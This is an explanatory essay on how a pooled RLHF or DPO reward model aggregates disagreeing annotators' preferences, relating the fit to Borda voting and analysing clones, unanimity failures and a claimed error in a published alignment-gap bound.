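# Why one reward model fails when human preferences differ between groups

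## From human comparisons to one reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a single score. They then adjust the language model until its responses score well. The method became famous with ChatGPT, and it is appealing because most people find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write down what makes it good.

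The people who make the comparisons are usually called annotators, and they disagree. Standard practice ignores who made which choice and fits one reward model, called a pooled reward model, to all the comparisons. If annotators disagree only because of lapses in attention, pooling helps because the errors tend to cancel out. But if different groups want different things, the fitting procedure settles the conflict by a rule that nobody deliberately chose. The language model may then serve one group worse than another, or even serve people worse on average than it could have.

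### The pipeline

OpenAI trained InstructGPT with the standard method, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team started from GPT-3, a model that had learned only to predict the next word of a text. About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This stage, supervised fine-tuning, used about 13,000 prompts.

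The contractors also ranked four to nine of the model's responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs, each with a preferred response and a rejected one, and the team trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on such pairs.

The last stage needed no new human labels. The language model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), made high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the language model at this stage the policy. For each prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible responses.

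Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to plain GPT-3's about 85% of the time. But that figure measures how well the model pleases people much like those who trained it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned the model to a particular set of people, mostly their contractors and themselves.

### From choices to scores

A choice between two responses is either-or, and a reward is a number. The Bradley-Terry model connects them. It gives the probability that an annotator prefers response y₁ to response y₂ on prompt x as

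P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The formula turns the gap between two responses' rewards into the probability that a person prefers the higher-reward response. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every response's reward doesn't change these probabilities, because the gaps stay the same.

To find the rewards, developers minimise the logistic loss over all recorded comparisons, where y⁺ is the response the annotator chose and y⁻ the one the annotator rejected:

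Loss = − average of log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ).

The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one and large when it scores below. If annotators pick y₁ over y₂ in 65 of 100 comparisons, the best fit for that pair scores y₁ about 0.62 higher than y₂, because σ(0.62) ≈ 0.65.

The policy stage needs a brake, because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Developers therefore maximise

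average reward − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ ),

where π is the policy in training and π₀ is the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The objective pulls the policy towards high scores and charges it for drifting away from π₀, at a price β, the KL coefficient.

The exact solution to this problem is π(y | x) proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ). A reward gap of 1 therefore multiplies the odds between two responses by e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that an error in combining people's preferences can look minor in the reward model and grow large in the policy.

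*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses the same solution to remove the separate reward model. The equation that gives the best policy for a reward function can also be solved for the reward. Any policy therefore implies a reward, equal to β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts two rewards for the same prompt, so developers can put the expression straight into the logistic loss and train the policy on the comparisons in a single stage. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is simpler to run than RLHF, and according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) it has become a standard alternative for open-weight models.

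DPO skips the explicit reward model, but it still fits one implicit reward to everyone's choices. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) calls this the preference homogeneity assumption and notes that RLHF shares it.

### Where learned preferences stand today

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as now one part of post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the question-and-answer format. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improves performance where a program can check the result, as in much of mathematics. Preference tuning, where RLHF is the dominant method, handles style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. People's tastes probably differ on these qualities.

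Some developers replace part of the human labelling with AI feedback. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers against a list of principles. Halpern and colleagues note that this doesn't solve the aggregation problem, because someone still has to combine people's views into one list and decide what happens when two principles conflict.

Written rubrics, which list the criteria for a good answer to a given prompt, now also supply rewards on open-ended tasks. *C2* (2026) reports that most rubrics come from human annotators or proprietary models. Newer systems train a model to write them, again using pairwise comparisons. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains a rubric writer and a judge together to predict which of two responses is labeled "preferred". In its formal set-up, each training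 record contains a prompt, two responses and the label, but doesn't record who chose. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) rewards its rubric writer for agreeing with human choices, formatting correctly and scoring well with an AI judge. Only the agreement term rests directly on human comparisons. Systems like these pool people's preferences one step earlier, when they train the rubric writer.

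### Where the assumption of one person enters

Suppose that the annotators fall into groups, and that group g supplies a share w_g of the comparisons. Each group has its own reward function r_g and follows the Bradley-Terry model. What the pooled data show is then a mixture:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = Σ w_g · σ( r_g(x, y₁) − r_g(x, y₂) ).

The observed preference probability is the average of the groups' probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the comparisons. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the pooled loss pulls the fitted model towards this average. A group that is common among users but rare among annotators therefore has little influence on the fitted model.

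Take two groups with shares of 70% and 30%. The larger group values y₁ above y₂ by 2 points, and the smaller group values y₂ above y₁ by 2 points. The larger group picks y₁ 88% of the time and the smaller group 12% of the time, so the pooled data show y₁ winning 65% of comparisons. A Bradley-Terry fit to that pair gives a gap of 0.63 in favour of y₁. That is the profile of one person with a mild leaning towards y₁ and an unsteady hand, and no such person exists in the example. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this invented annotator a "mythical" user. Nor is 0.63 the average of what the groups want, which would be 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8. (With many responses, the order of the fitted rewards follows a voting tally, the Borda score.)

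Policy training then amplifies the difference in reward. With β at 0.1, a gap of 0.63 multiplies the odds in favour of y₁ by more than 500. If the starting model gave the two responses equal chances, the trained policy gives y₁ about 99.8% of their combined probability, even though the annotators were split 70–30.

With three or more responses, a single set of rewards generally cannot reproduce the mixture. Suppose the larger group places a third response, y₃, 2 points below y₂, and the smaller group places it 2 points above y₂. In the pooled data, y₁ beats y₂ 65% of the time, and y₂ beats y₃ 65% of the time. A single Bradley-Terry model that matches both rates would predict that y₁ beats y₃ 78% of the time, since the two reward gaps add up. The actual rate in the mixture is 69%. Shirali and colleagues prove that a mixture of Bradley-Terry models is not itself a Bradley-Terry model, so more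 data of the same kind will not eliminate the error.

The literature uses the letters β and η for different things. From here on, w is a group's share of the comparisons, which Chakraborty and colleagues write as η. β is the KL coefficient, where a smaller value lets the policy move further. Halpern and colleagues use β for the inverse, so a larger value lets the policy move further in their survey. η is choice sharpness, which Gölz and colleagues write as β. They scale every user's utilities from 0 to 1 and assume that a user prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ( η · (u(y₁) − u(y₂)) ). People nearly always pick what they value more when η is large, and pick almost at random when it is close to zero.

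### Three sources of disagreement

The InstructGPT annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. What the other 27% means depends on why they disagreed.

The 65% win rate for y₁ in the earlier pair could have different causes. Everyone might prefer y₁ but click at random 70% of the time. Everyone might value y₁ only slightly more and waver between the two. Or annotators might have stable differences in what they want, with 65% choosing y₁ every time and 35% choosing y₂ every time. The pooled reward model receives the same number and fits the same gap in each case, but the consequences differ greatly. If the annotators were careless, y₁ is the right answer for everyone. If they wavered, the choice hardly matters. If their preferences differ stably, a policy that always answers y₁ will always give 35% of people the response they do not want.

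Asking the same annotator the same question again would help to separate these cases, since careless or wavering people change their answers and people with settled preferences mostly do not. Having several annotators label the same pair would at least show where they disagree. But because of the cost, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most comparisons. They did test how well reward models trained on labels from four-fifths of their contractors predicted the preferences of the rest. Accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 69.6%. That is mildly reassuring about the contractors, but the team had selected them partly for agreeing with its own researchers, so the result is weak evidence about a wider public.

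Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not given to the reward model. This includes the annotator's identity and the instructions. For example, Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset combines comparisons that reward helpfulness with comparisons that reward harmlessness, and the two criteria can conflict even if the same person applies both. A split in the data therefore does not by itself prove that there are two groups of people with different preferences. How much of the disagreement in real data follows group lines has to be measured, and cannot be determined by a proof that assumes groups with fixed preferences.

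### Three claims of failure

People who say a pooled reward model fails may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

One claim is that some group gets a worse policy than it could have had. Chakraborty and colleagues measure this loss with the alignment gap, the difference in score between the policy that would be best for the group alone and the policy that RLHF produces. Both are scored by the group's own reward minus the KL penalty. Showing this loss requires knowing who belongs to the group and what its members want. Some gap is to be expected, because any single policy disappoints somebody when people want incompatible things, as Ouyang and colleagues concede. The important questions are how large the gap is and which groups it affects.

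Another claim is that the average user loses, meaning that some other single policy would give higher average utility. In a hypothetical case from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most of them are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose that 80 students in 100 each gain 1 point from this and the other 20 each lose 10. The total falls by 120 points, so the average user is worse off. If the 20 lose only 3 points each, the total rises by 20 and the average user is better off, although the low-income students still lose. The votes could be identical in both versions, so evidence for this claim must include how much people care, on a scale that allows comparison between them, as well as which response they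 pick. Gölz and colleagues express the loss as distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

Neither kind of loss establishes the remaining claim, that a different method would do better. Gölz and colleagues prove that when each user supplies a single comparison, every method loses some average utility in some cases, so part of the loss may come from the data rather than the pooling. Testing the claim requires running the methods on the same human comparisons, with the same limit on drift from the starting model and a standard of success that the researchers fix in advance. Researchers disagree about that standard. Chakraborty and colleagues train for the worst-off group, while Shirali and colleagues argue for the average reward across user types. A method that helps the worst-off group slightly but makes everyone else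 much worse off would meet the first standard but not the second.

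## What a pooled reward model computes when annotators disagree

With only two responses, the one that wins more comparisons gets the higher pooled reward. With three or more, the fitted rewards usually can't reproduce every win rate. But if each response's reward can take any value, the fitted rewards rank the responses by Borda score, which is a response's average probability of beating another candidate.

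The name comes from a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in 18th-century France. Each voter ranks the candidates and gives each one a point for every rival ranked below it. The candidate with the most points wins. Dividing a candidate's points by the number of voters and the number of rivals gives its average win rate, so the voting rule and the score rank candidates in the same order.

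### Why the fit follows the Borda score

Take one prompt with m candidate responses. Let p(a, c) be the share of comparisons between a and c that a wins, so that p(a, c) + p(c, a) = 1. Assume that annotators compare every pair equally often, and that there are enough comparisons to make these shares exact. The logistic loss is then

L(r) = − Σ [ p(a, c) · log σ( r(a) − r(c) ) + p(c, a) · log σ( r(c) − r(a) ) ],

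where the sum runs over all pairs of responses. To find the minimum, differentiate with respect to the reward of one response, a. The derivative of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), and σ(−t) equals 1 − σ(t). After some cancelling, the pair of a and c contributes

σ( r(a) − r(c) ) − p(a, c),

which is the predicted win rate minus the observed one. Adding up over all rivals of a and setting the total to zero gives

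Σ σ( r(a) − r(c) ) = Σ p(a, c), with both sums over every c other than a.

So at the minimum of the loss, the model's predicted wins for each response add up to its actual wins, though predictions for individual pairs can still be wrong. In the earlier example with groups of 70% and 30%, y₁ beat y₂ in 65% of comparisons and beat y₃ in 69%. The best single fit spaces the three rewards about 0.49 apart and predicts 62% and 73%. Both predictions are wrong, but they have the same average as the actual rates, about 67%.

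The right-hand side of the equation is m − 1 times the Borda score of a. The left-hand side is awkward to compare across responses, because each response's sum leaves out a different term. The fix is to let every response also play against itself, which adds σ(0) = ½ to both sides. Define

F(t) = Σ σ( t − r(c) ), with the sum now over all m responses.

Then F( r(a) ) = (m − 1) · Borda(a) + ½ for every response a. F is the same function for every response, and it always increases with t because σ does. One response therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

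The loss has no minimum if a response wins all its comparisons, because raising that response's reward always lowers the loss further. Theorists deal with this by adding a small penalty, (λ/2) · Σ r(a)², to the loss. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that each response's average observed win rate then equals its average predicted win rate plus λ · r(a). This sum increases with r(a), so the rewards still rank responses by their average observed win rates.

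Halpern and colleagues prove the theorem for responses drawn independently from any distribution, with the Borda score averaged over that same distribution. If some pairs appear more often than independent draws would produce, the fitted order can differ from the Borda order. The theorem also assumes that each reward can be set freely, but a real reward model uses the same parameters to score every prompt and response.

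### Hidden context

Mathematicians knew the core of this result long before language models existed. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation that sets predicted wins equal to actual wins back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results. Bradley and Terry found it independently in 1952, as did others later. They all assumed that a single Bradley-Terry model had generated the data. Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues stated the link to Borda voting in nearly its present form in 2009.

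Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the theorem to RLHF in 2023, asking what it implies when no single Bradley-Terry model generated the data. They write a person's utility as u(a, z), where a is the response and z is the context hidden from the reward model. The theorem uses only the pooled win rates, so it holds whatever z is. An and Du (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that the training objective applies the Borda rule even when designers intend to be neutral.

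The team first checked the theory on artificial data, with options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility equals its number. From 0.8 upwards, half of the hidden contexts double that value and the other half reduce it to zero. Average utility therefore rises steadily over the whole range, but the Borda score falls from about 0.9 just below the threshold to about 0.45 just above it, because the option now ranks at the bottom in half of the contexts. The fitted reward tracked the Borda score closely and diverged from average utility.

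The researchers also tried this with real text, using the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF. They fine-tuned three reward models from Llama 2 7B, one on each kind of comparison and one on the mixture, and tested them on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour. The model trained on helpfulness alone scored the harmful response higher in 52% of pairs, the one trained on harmlessness alone in 4%, and the pooled model in 25%. The pooled model picked the more helpful of two ordinary answers 68% of the time, compared with 73% for the helpfulness model and about 50%, which is chance, for the harmlessness model.

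This is a clear case of one reward model resolving a conflict it had no information about, but the researchers had to alter the data to produce it. In the original data, the prompts for the two criteria look very different, so a pooled model could use the prompt to predict which criterion applied. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. For groups of people, I would conclude that pooling does harm when the prompt doesn't reveal whose preferences, or which standard, the label reflects.

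### What the votes leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues' example of a college-admissions chatbot shows that a Borda score can leave out how strongly users prefer one response to another. Let A be general advice and B be information about grants for low-income students. The paper gives no utilities, so suppose that 80% of users value A at 0.1 and B at 0, and the other 20% value A at 0 and B at 1. Everyone picks the response they value more.

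| | 80% of users | 20% of users | Average utility | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, general advice | 0.1 | 0 | 0.08 | 80% |
| B, grant information | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 20% |

The pooled fit scores A above B by ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39, even though B is worth two and a half times as much as A to users on average.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a response's Borda score as its average percentile, which is the fraction of candidates it beats in each annotator's own ordering, with ties counting half, averaged over annotators. Average utility is calculated by averaging the annotators' utilities directly, without converting them to percentiles. The conversion compresses extreme utilities, so a person who desperately needs an answer counts no more than a person who mildly prefers it.

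The example depends on people choosing without error. If they chose noisily, following the Bradley-Terry formula with the same utilities, the 80% would pick A only 52% of the time because they are nearly indifferent, and B would win about 53% of comparisons overall.

### The majority can lose too

Pooling amounts to majority rule when there are two responses, but not necessarily when there are three. Suppose that 60 people rank three responses A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A.

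| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

A is the first choice of 60 people in 100, so it beats each rival head to head, which makes it a Condorcet winner. The pooled fit still gives B the highest reward, about 0.31 above A, because B wins so many comparisons against C. A model with those rewards predicts that people will choose B over A 58% of the time, but they do so only 40% of the time. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the gap multiplies the odds in B's favour by about 21.

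If the developers remove C, the annotators' preferences between A and B stay the same, but that comparison is the only one left. A wins it 60 to 40, so the reward model scores A above B by 0.41. The order of A and B therefore depends on which third answer the developers showed.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, tested this case in a training pipeline, with colours in place of responses. Three-fifths of the simulated people preferred blue to red and red to green, while the rest preferred red to green and green to blue. The team sampled 2,048 comparisons, fitted a reward model to them and used PPO to train Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, to name its favourite colour. The trained model answered red almost every time. When the team left green out of the data, it almost always answered blue.

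In a third run, equal numbers of people held the rankings red–blue–green, green–red–blue and blue–green–red. Every colour then has a Borda score of one half, and majorities prefer red to blue, blue to green and green to red. The trained policy nevertheless chose green with a probability of essentially one. When the scores tie, random variation in training seems to determine which colour the policy favours.

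These toy experiments use one prompt and three one-word answers. They show that the theorem still holds with a neural reward model and PPO, but they don't measure how often real preferences have the pattern needed for the majority to lose. The example does show that a pooled reward sometimes favors a compromise over the larger group's preferred answer, depending partly on the set of candidate answers.

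### Near-duplicate answers

That dependence on the candidates is awkward for language models, because a language model usually generates the candidates. Among ten answers to the same question, several may be paraphrases of one another. In voting theory, near-identical candidates are called clones, and they are a long-standing problem for Borda's rule.

Suppose people prefer A to B in 60% of comparisons, A to D in 60%, and B to D in 75%. The mean win rates are 0.60 for A and 0.575 for B, so A gets the highest reward. If we add a paraphrase of D that people cannot tell from the original, it loses to A and B as often as D does. A's mean stays at 0.60, but B's rises to (0.40 + 0.75 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.63 because its win rate against D now counts twice, so B gets the highest reward.

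Procaccia and colleagues turn the intuition into a formal requirement. Adding a response very close to an existing one, as measured for example by the distance between their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content), should barely change any of the learned rewards. They prove that the standard fit violates this requirement. They propose weighting each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies nearer to it than to any other candidate, and weighting each comparison by the product of its two responses' weights. Ten paraphrases then share roughly the weight of one answer. They prove that this weighted fit meets the requirement. In a small case study, language models annotated answers to a single prompt, once with cloned answers in the set and once without. The clones changed the standard fit's rewards significantly more than the weighted fit's.

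The remedy requires someone to first decide which responses count as close, and Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee holds only relative to that decision. Two answers about a medical treatment can differ only by the word "not" and still be close together in an embedding.

### Overruling unanimous opinion

An unrestricted fit at least preserves unanimous preferences. If every annotator ranks x above y, then anyone who prefers y to a third response z also prefers x to z. So x does at least as well as y against every other response and also beats y, which gives x the higher Borda score.

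Real reward models don't have that freedom, and the guarantee can fail without it. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies linear rewards, which are weighted sums of fixed features of the response. This approximates one common design, in which developers train only a final layer on top of a pretrained model's embedding. The paper proves that a linear reward fitted with the logistic loss, or any of a broad class of convex losses, can rank two responses in the opposite order from the one every annotator prefers.

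In a small version of their construction, response a has feature values (2, 1), b has (1, 1) and c has (0, 0). Sixty per cent of annotators rank them a, b, c, and the rest rank them c, b, a. The rewards that best fit these rankings are evenly spaced, at about 0.54, 0.27 and 0. A weight of about 0.27 on the first feature and zero on the second produces these rewards.

But everyone might like the second feature. Weights of (1, 2) for the majority and (−2, 1) for the minority produce exactly these two rankings. Suppose each response also has a near-twin, with 0.01 less of the first feature and 0.01 more of the second. Every annotator prefers every twin to its original. Yet the refitted weights move only slightly, to about 0.25 and 0.05, so each twin scores lower than its original. The unanimous comparisons have little effect because a comparison's influence on the weights is proportional to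 the difference between the two responses' features, which is only 0.01 for these pairs, compared with 1 and 2 among a, b and c.

In Ge and colleagues' full example, the fitted reward also fails to reproduce the majority's ranking of the six candidates, even though a linear reward could express that ranking (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

In my small version, the twins lose by 0.002, which changes the odds between the two by about 2% at a KL coefficient of 0.1. Under the theorem, the order can be wrong, but the error has no guaranteed minimum size. Perfect unanimity is also rare. Halpern and colleagues still defend the test, arguing that every standard voting rule passes it, so a method that fails it ignores the strongest possible signal of agreement. The linear case is a simplification, since many developers train the embedding along with the final layer. However,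 Halpern and colleagues report that *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) extends the failure to richer classes of reward model.

Ge and colleagues design a better linear rule, which respects both unanimity and any majority ranking that a linear reward can express. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm that violates these two requirements less often than a linear Bradley-Terry fit on both synthetic and real preference data. The results on real data suggest that the violations also occur outside examples built to show them.

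### An incentive to misreport

The 60 people who rank A first, B second and C third can stop B from winning by lying about a comparison that doesn't involve A. When shown B and C, they pick C. Each person who does this moves a win from B to C, which has no chance of winning overall. If 20 of the 60 do it, B's mean win rate falls from 0.7 to 0.6 and ties with A's. If 21 do it, A wins.

Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that annotators who want to steer the model may do better by misstating their preferences, because the pooled fit acts as a Borda count. Switching to another voting rule would not remove the problem. Under the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, every deterministic rule for choosing among three or more options is open to this kind of manipulation, unless it makes one voter a dictator or rules out all but two options in advance.

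This result is about incentives and provides no evidence that annotators behave this way. A contractor paid to label unrelated prompts has little reason to do this, and would need a good idea of how everyone else votes. Organised users who give feedback on a public chatbot are a more plausible worry, especially on topics where they already know which answers are competing.

### The case for Borda

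Borda is still a defensible rule. In the example where it overrides the majority, B is everyone's first or second choice, while A is the last choice of 40 people in 100. If one chatbot has to give all of them the same answer, B is quite a reasonable pick. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability over strong support from a narrower majority, and as marking down responses that polarise. The standard complaint is that the winner may be bland, because answers that nobody minds can beat answers that some people love and others hate.

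There is also an argument for having a pooled reward model ignore how strongly annotators feel. In the admissions example, accounting for intensity would have helped the students who needed the grant. But a rule that follows the strongest preferences also gives power to whoever holds the most extreme views, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this could be quite dangerous.

They also prove that pooling preserves the ranking by average utility under certain conditions. Each person's utility for a response can be written as the average utility plus a personal deviation. If the deviations are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each response, then under a mild further condition the Borda order matches the average-utility order. Pooling distorts the ranking only when disagreement is larger, or more lopsided, for some responses than for others. The grant information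 is an example, because most people barely care about it and a few care enormously.

There is a practical argument as well. RLHF data usually consist of isolated comparisons, with no record of anyone's full ranking. Many voting rules award points by position, such as one point for a first place and nothing otherwise. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda is the only rule of this type that the pooled win rates suffice to compute. Developers who want a different positional rule would have to collect different data. (Some rules outside this family, including the one that follows, also need only win rates.)

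### If developers take a majority vote first

Some developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent deployments do this and treat the discarded minority labels as noise. If the panels are large enough to reflect the whole population, each pair then has one consistent winner, which changes the voting rule to Copeland's rule. The fit ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. In the example with 60 and 40 people, A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so the majority's favourite ranks first, and it would still rank first if C were removed.

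Real panels are small, and their size, which looks like a matter of budget, can decide which answer the reward model ranks first. With three annotators per pair, a panel prefers A to B with probability 0.65 and A to C with the same probability, while B always beats C. The mean win rates are then 0.65 for A and 0.68 for B, so B still ranks first. With five annotators per pair, they are 0.68 for A and 0.66 for B, so A ranks first.

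Some of the other defects remain. Copeland's rule is also sensitive to clones when majority preferences run in a circle. If A beats B, B beats D and D beats A, each has one win. Adding a paraphrase of D gives B a second win and the lead. Ge and colleagues also prove that every linear rule that uses only majority preferences violates unanimity in some cases, so cleaning the labels this way cannot ensure that a linear reward respects unanimity.

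Majority voting also discards how divided people were, since a 51 to 49 split gets the same label as a 99 to 1 split. In the admissions example, the pooled fit put general advice ahead by 1.39. With panels of three, grant information wins only 10% of the votes, and the gap grows to 2.15. With very large panels, grant information wins no votes, so the data no longer reflect the 20% of students who needed the grant, and only the penalty on large rewards keeps the gap finite.

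## What theory proves about losses to minority groups

The Borda result shows which response the pooled reward ranks first, but not how much a group loses when its favourite comes second. Chakraborty and colleagues address this loss in what they call an impossibility theorem, which sets a minimum for a group's alignment gap, its loss under RLHF compared with a policy trained for it alone. The minimum grows as the group's preferences diverge from everyone else's. The idea behind the theorem is right, but the published formula contains an error. Even a corrected version doesn't show that another way of training a single model would serve the group better.

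### The theorem

Chakraborty and colleagues measure disagreement between two groups by total variation distance. To compute it, take the absolute difference between the two groups' probabilities for each outcome, add these differences up, and halve the sum. With two responses, the distance is the difference between the rates at which the groups pick y₁. In the earlier example, the larger group picks y₁ 88% of the time and the smaller group 12%, so the distance is 0.76.

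The theorem assumes linear rewards. Each prompt and response has a list of numerical features, ψ, and the reward is a weighted sum of them with weights φ. Let φ* be the weights that fit the pooled data and φ_u the weights that fit group u. The proof begins with a lemma about how far apart these must be:

‖φ* − φ_u‖ ≥ ε · (1 − w) / (4D).

The left-hand side is the distance between the two sets of weights. On the right, w is group u's share of the comparisons, D is an upper limit on the length of any feature vector, and ε measures how far group u is from the other groups. It equals the distance from u to some other group j, minus the largest distance from j to any group except u. The lemma applies only if ε is positive. With two groups there is nothing to subtract, so ε is the distance between them.

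Pooled choice rates are a weighted average of the groups' rates, so they must differ from group u's rates by at least ε(1 − w). In the example, ε is 0.76 and 1 − w is 0.7 for the smaller group, which gives a gap of 0.53. This matches the pooled data, where y₁ wins 65% of comparisons, 53 percentage points above the smaller group's rate. Choice rates can change by at most 4D per unit of change in the reward model's weights, so a difference in rates implies a difference in those weights.

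The theorem converts this difference into a loss:

alignment gap ≥ λ / (64 β² L) · ε(1 − w) / D².

Here β is the KL coefficient, and L is 1/c, where c is the smallest probability the policies give to any response. λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the features of all the responses. If some change in the weights would leave every reward the same, λ is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing.

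### An error in the published bound

The appendix derives a bound proportional to the square of ‖φ* − φ_u‖ and then applies the lemma. Squaring the lemma's bound gives ε²(1 − w)² / (16D²), but the proof has ε(1 − w) / (16D²), with only the denominator squared. Since ε and 1 − w are at most 1, the printed bound is larger than the argument supports.

The printed inequality is false in a small example with two equal-sized groups and two responses, y₁ and y₂. The only feature equals 1 for y₁ and −1 for y₂. One group values y₁ above y₂ by 0.02, and the other values y₂ above y₁ by the same amount. The pooled reward is zero for both responses, so a model that starts out choosing each half the time continues to do so. With β at 0.1, the second group's best policy would choose y₂ 55% of the time, and that group's alignment gap is about 0.0005. The printed theorem gives a lower bound of 0.007, about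 14 times the actual gap.

The proof has three smaller flaws. It omits a factor of β when it converts a difference between policies into a loss, it uses L where its own argument requires L², and it drops the term that makes each policy's probabilities add up to 1. Repairing all of them for a single prompt gives

alignment gap ≥ λ · ε²(1 − w)² / (32 β L² D²),

with λ calculated after subtracting each feature's average over the responses. The paper's acknowledgements thank two readers, Rui Yang and Han Zhao, for finding a bug in an earlier proof of the lemma. That was a separate problem. The current proof of the lemma works if some set of weights reproduces the pooled choice rates exactly, but with three or more responses a single Bradley-Terry model usually can't do this.

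The qualitative conclusion doesn't depend on any of these repairs. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, rewrite the training objective in a form that gives the alignment gap exactly:

alignment gap = β · KL( π ‖ π_u ),

where π is the deployed policy and π_u is the policy that would be best for group u. A KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The group therefore loses something whenever the deployed policy differs from its own best policy.

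### How much the group's size matters

Chakraborty and colleagues remark that the gap grows as a group's share of the data shrinks, and the exact formula shows by how much. The table lists the smaller group's gaps when two groups differ by 2 points in opposite directions and the model starts at 50–50.

| Smaller group's share | Gap at β = 1 | Gap at β = 0.1 | 1 − w | (1 − w)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
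| 50% | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 1.99 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 1.24 | 2.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 1% | 1.49 | 2.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The printed bound depends on a group's size only through the factor 1 − w, which rises from 0.5 to 0.9 as the group shrinks from half the data to a tenth. The corrected factor rises from 0.25 to 0.81, which is closer to how much the gap actually grows at β = 1. At β = 0.1, size hardly matters once a group is clearly outnumbered. A group with 30% of the comparisons already loses almost everything it could lose, because the policy nearly always gives the other group's answer.

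The bound is also a poor guide to which groups lose most. In the proof, the "minority" is the group whose preferences lie farthest from the others', whatever its size. Suppose one group supplies 60% of the comparisons and picks y₁ 90% of the time, while two groups with 20% each pick it 30% and 20% of the time. The largest group is then the minority, and the pooled rate is 64%. For the group that picks y₁ 20% of the time, the lemma's argument guarantees a difference of only 8 percentage points from the pooled rate, but the actual difference is 44. For the group that picks it 30% of the time, ε is negative whichever comparison group one chooses, so the theorem doesn't apply, even though that group is 34 points from the pooled rate.

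The bound is also too weak to estimate the loss in a real language model. With N possible responses, the least likely has a probability of at most 1/N, which limits the corrected bound to about 1/(32βN). OPT-1.3B, one of the models in Xiao and colleagues' experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,272 word pieces, which allows about 10⁴⁷ responses that are just ten pieces long. The guaranteed loss is therefore practically zero. The actual loss may be large, but measuring it requires experiments.

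### Compared with what?

The theorem compares the policy RLHF produces with the policy that would be best for a group alone. If two groups have different best policies, no single policy can be ideal for both. At least one group will therefore have an alignment gap however developers choose the policy, including by a voting rule, a coin toss or a max-min objective.

In the example with shares of 70% and 30% and β at 1, pooled RLHF gives the smaller group a loss of 0.79 and the larger group a loss of 0.18. A policy that produced each response half the time would give both groups a loss of 0.43. This would be much better for the smaller group, but it would raise the average loss per user from 0.36 to 0.43. The theorem does not establish which policy is preferable.

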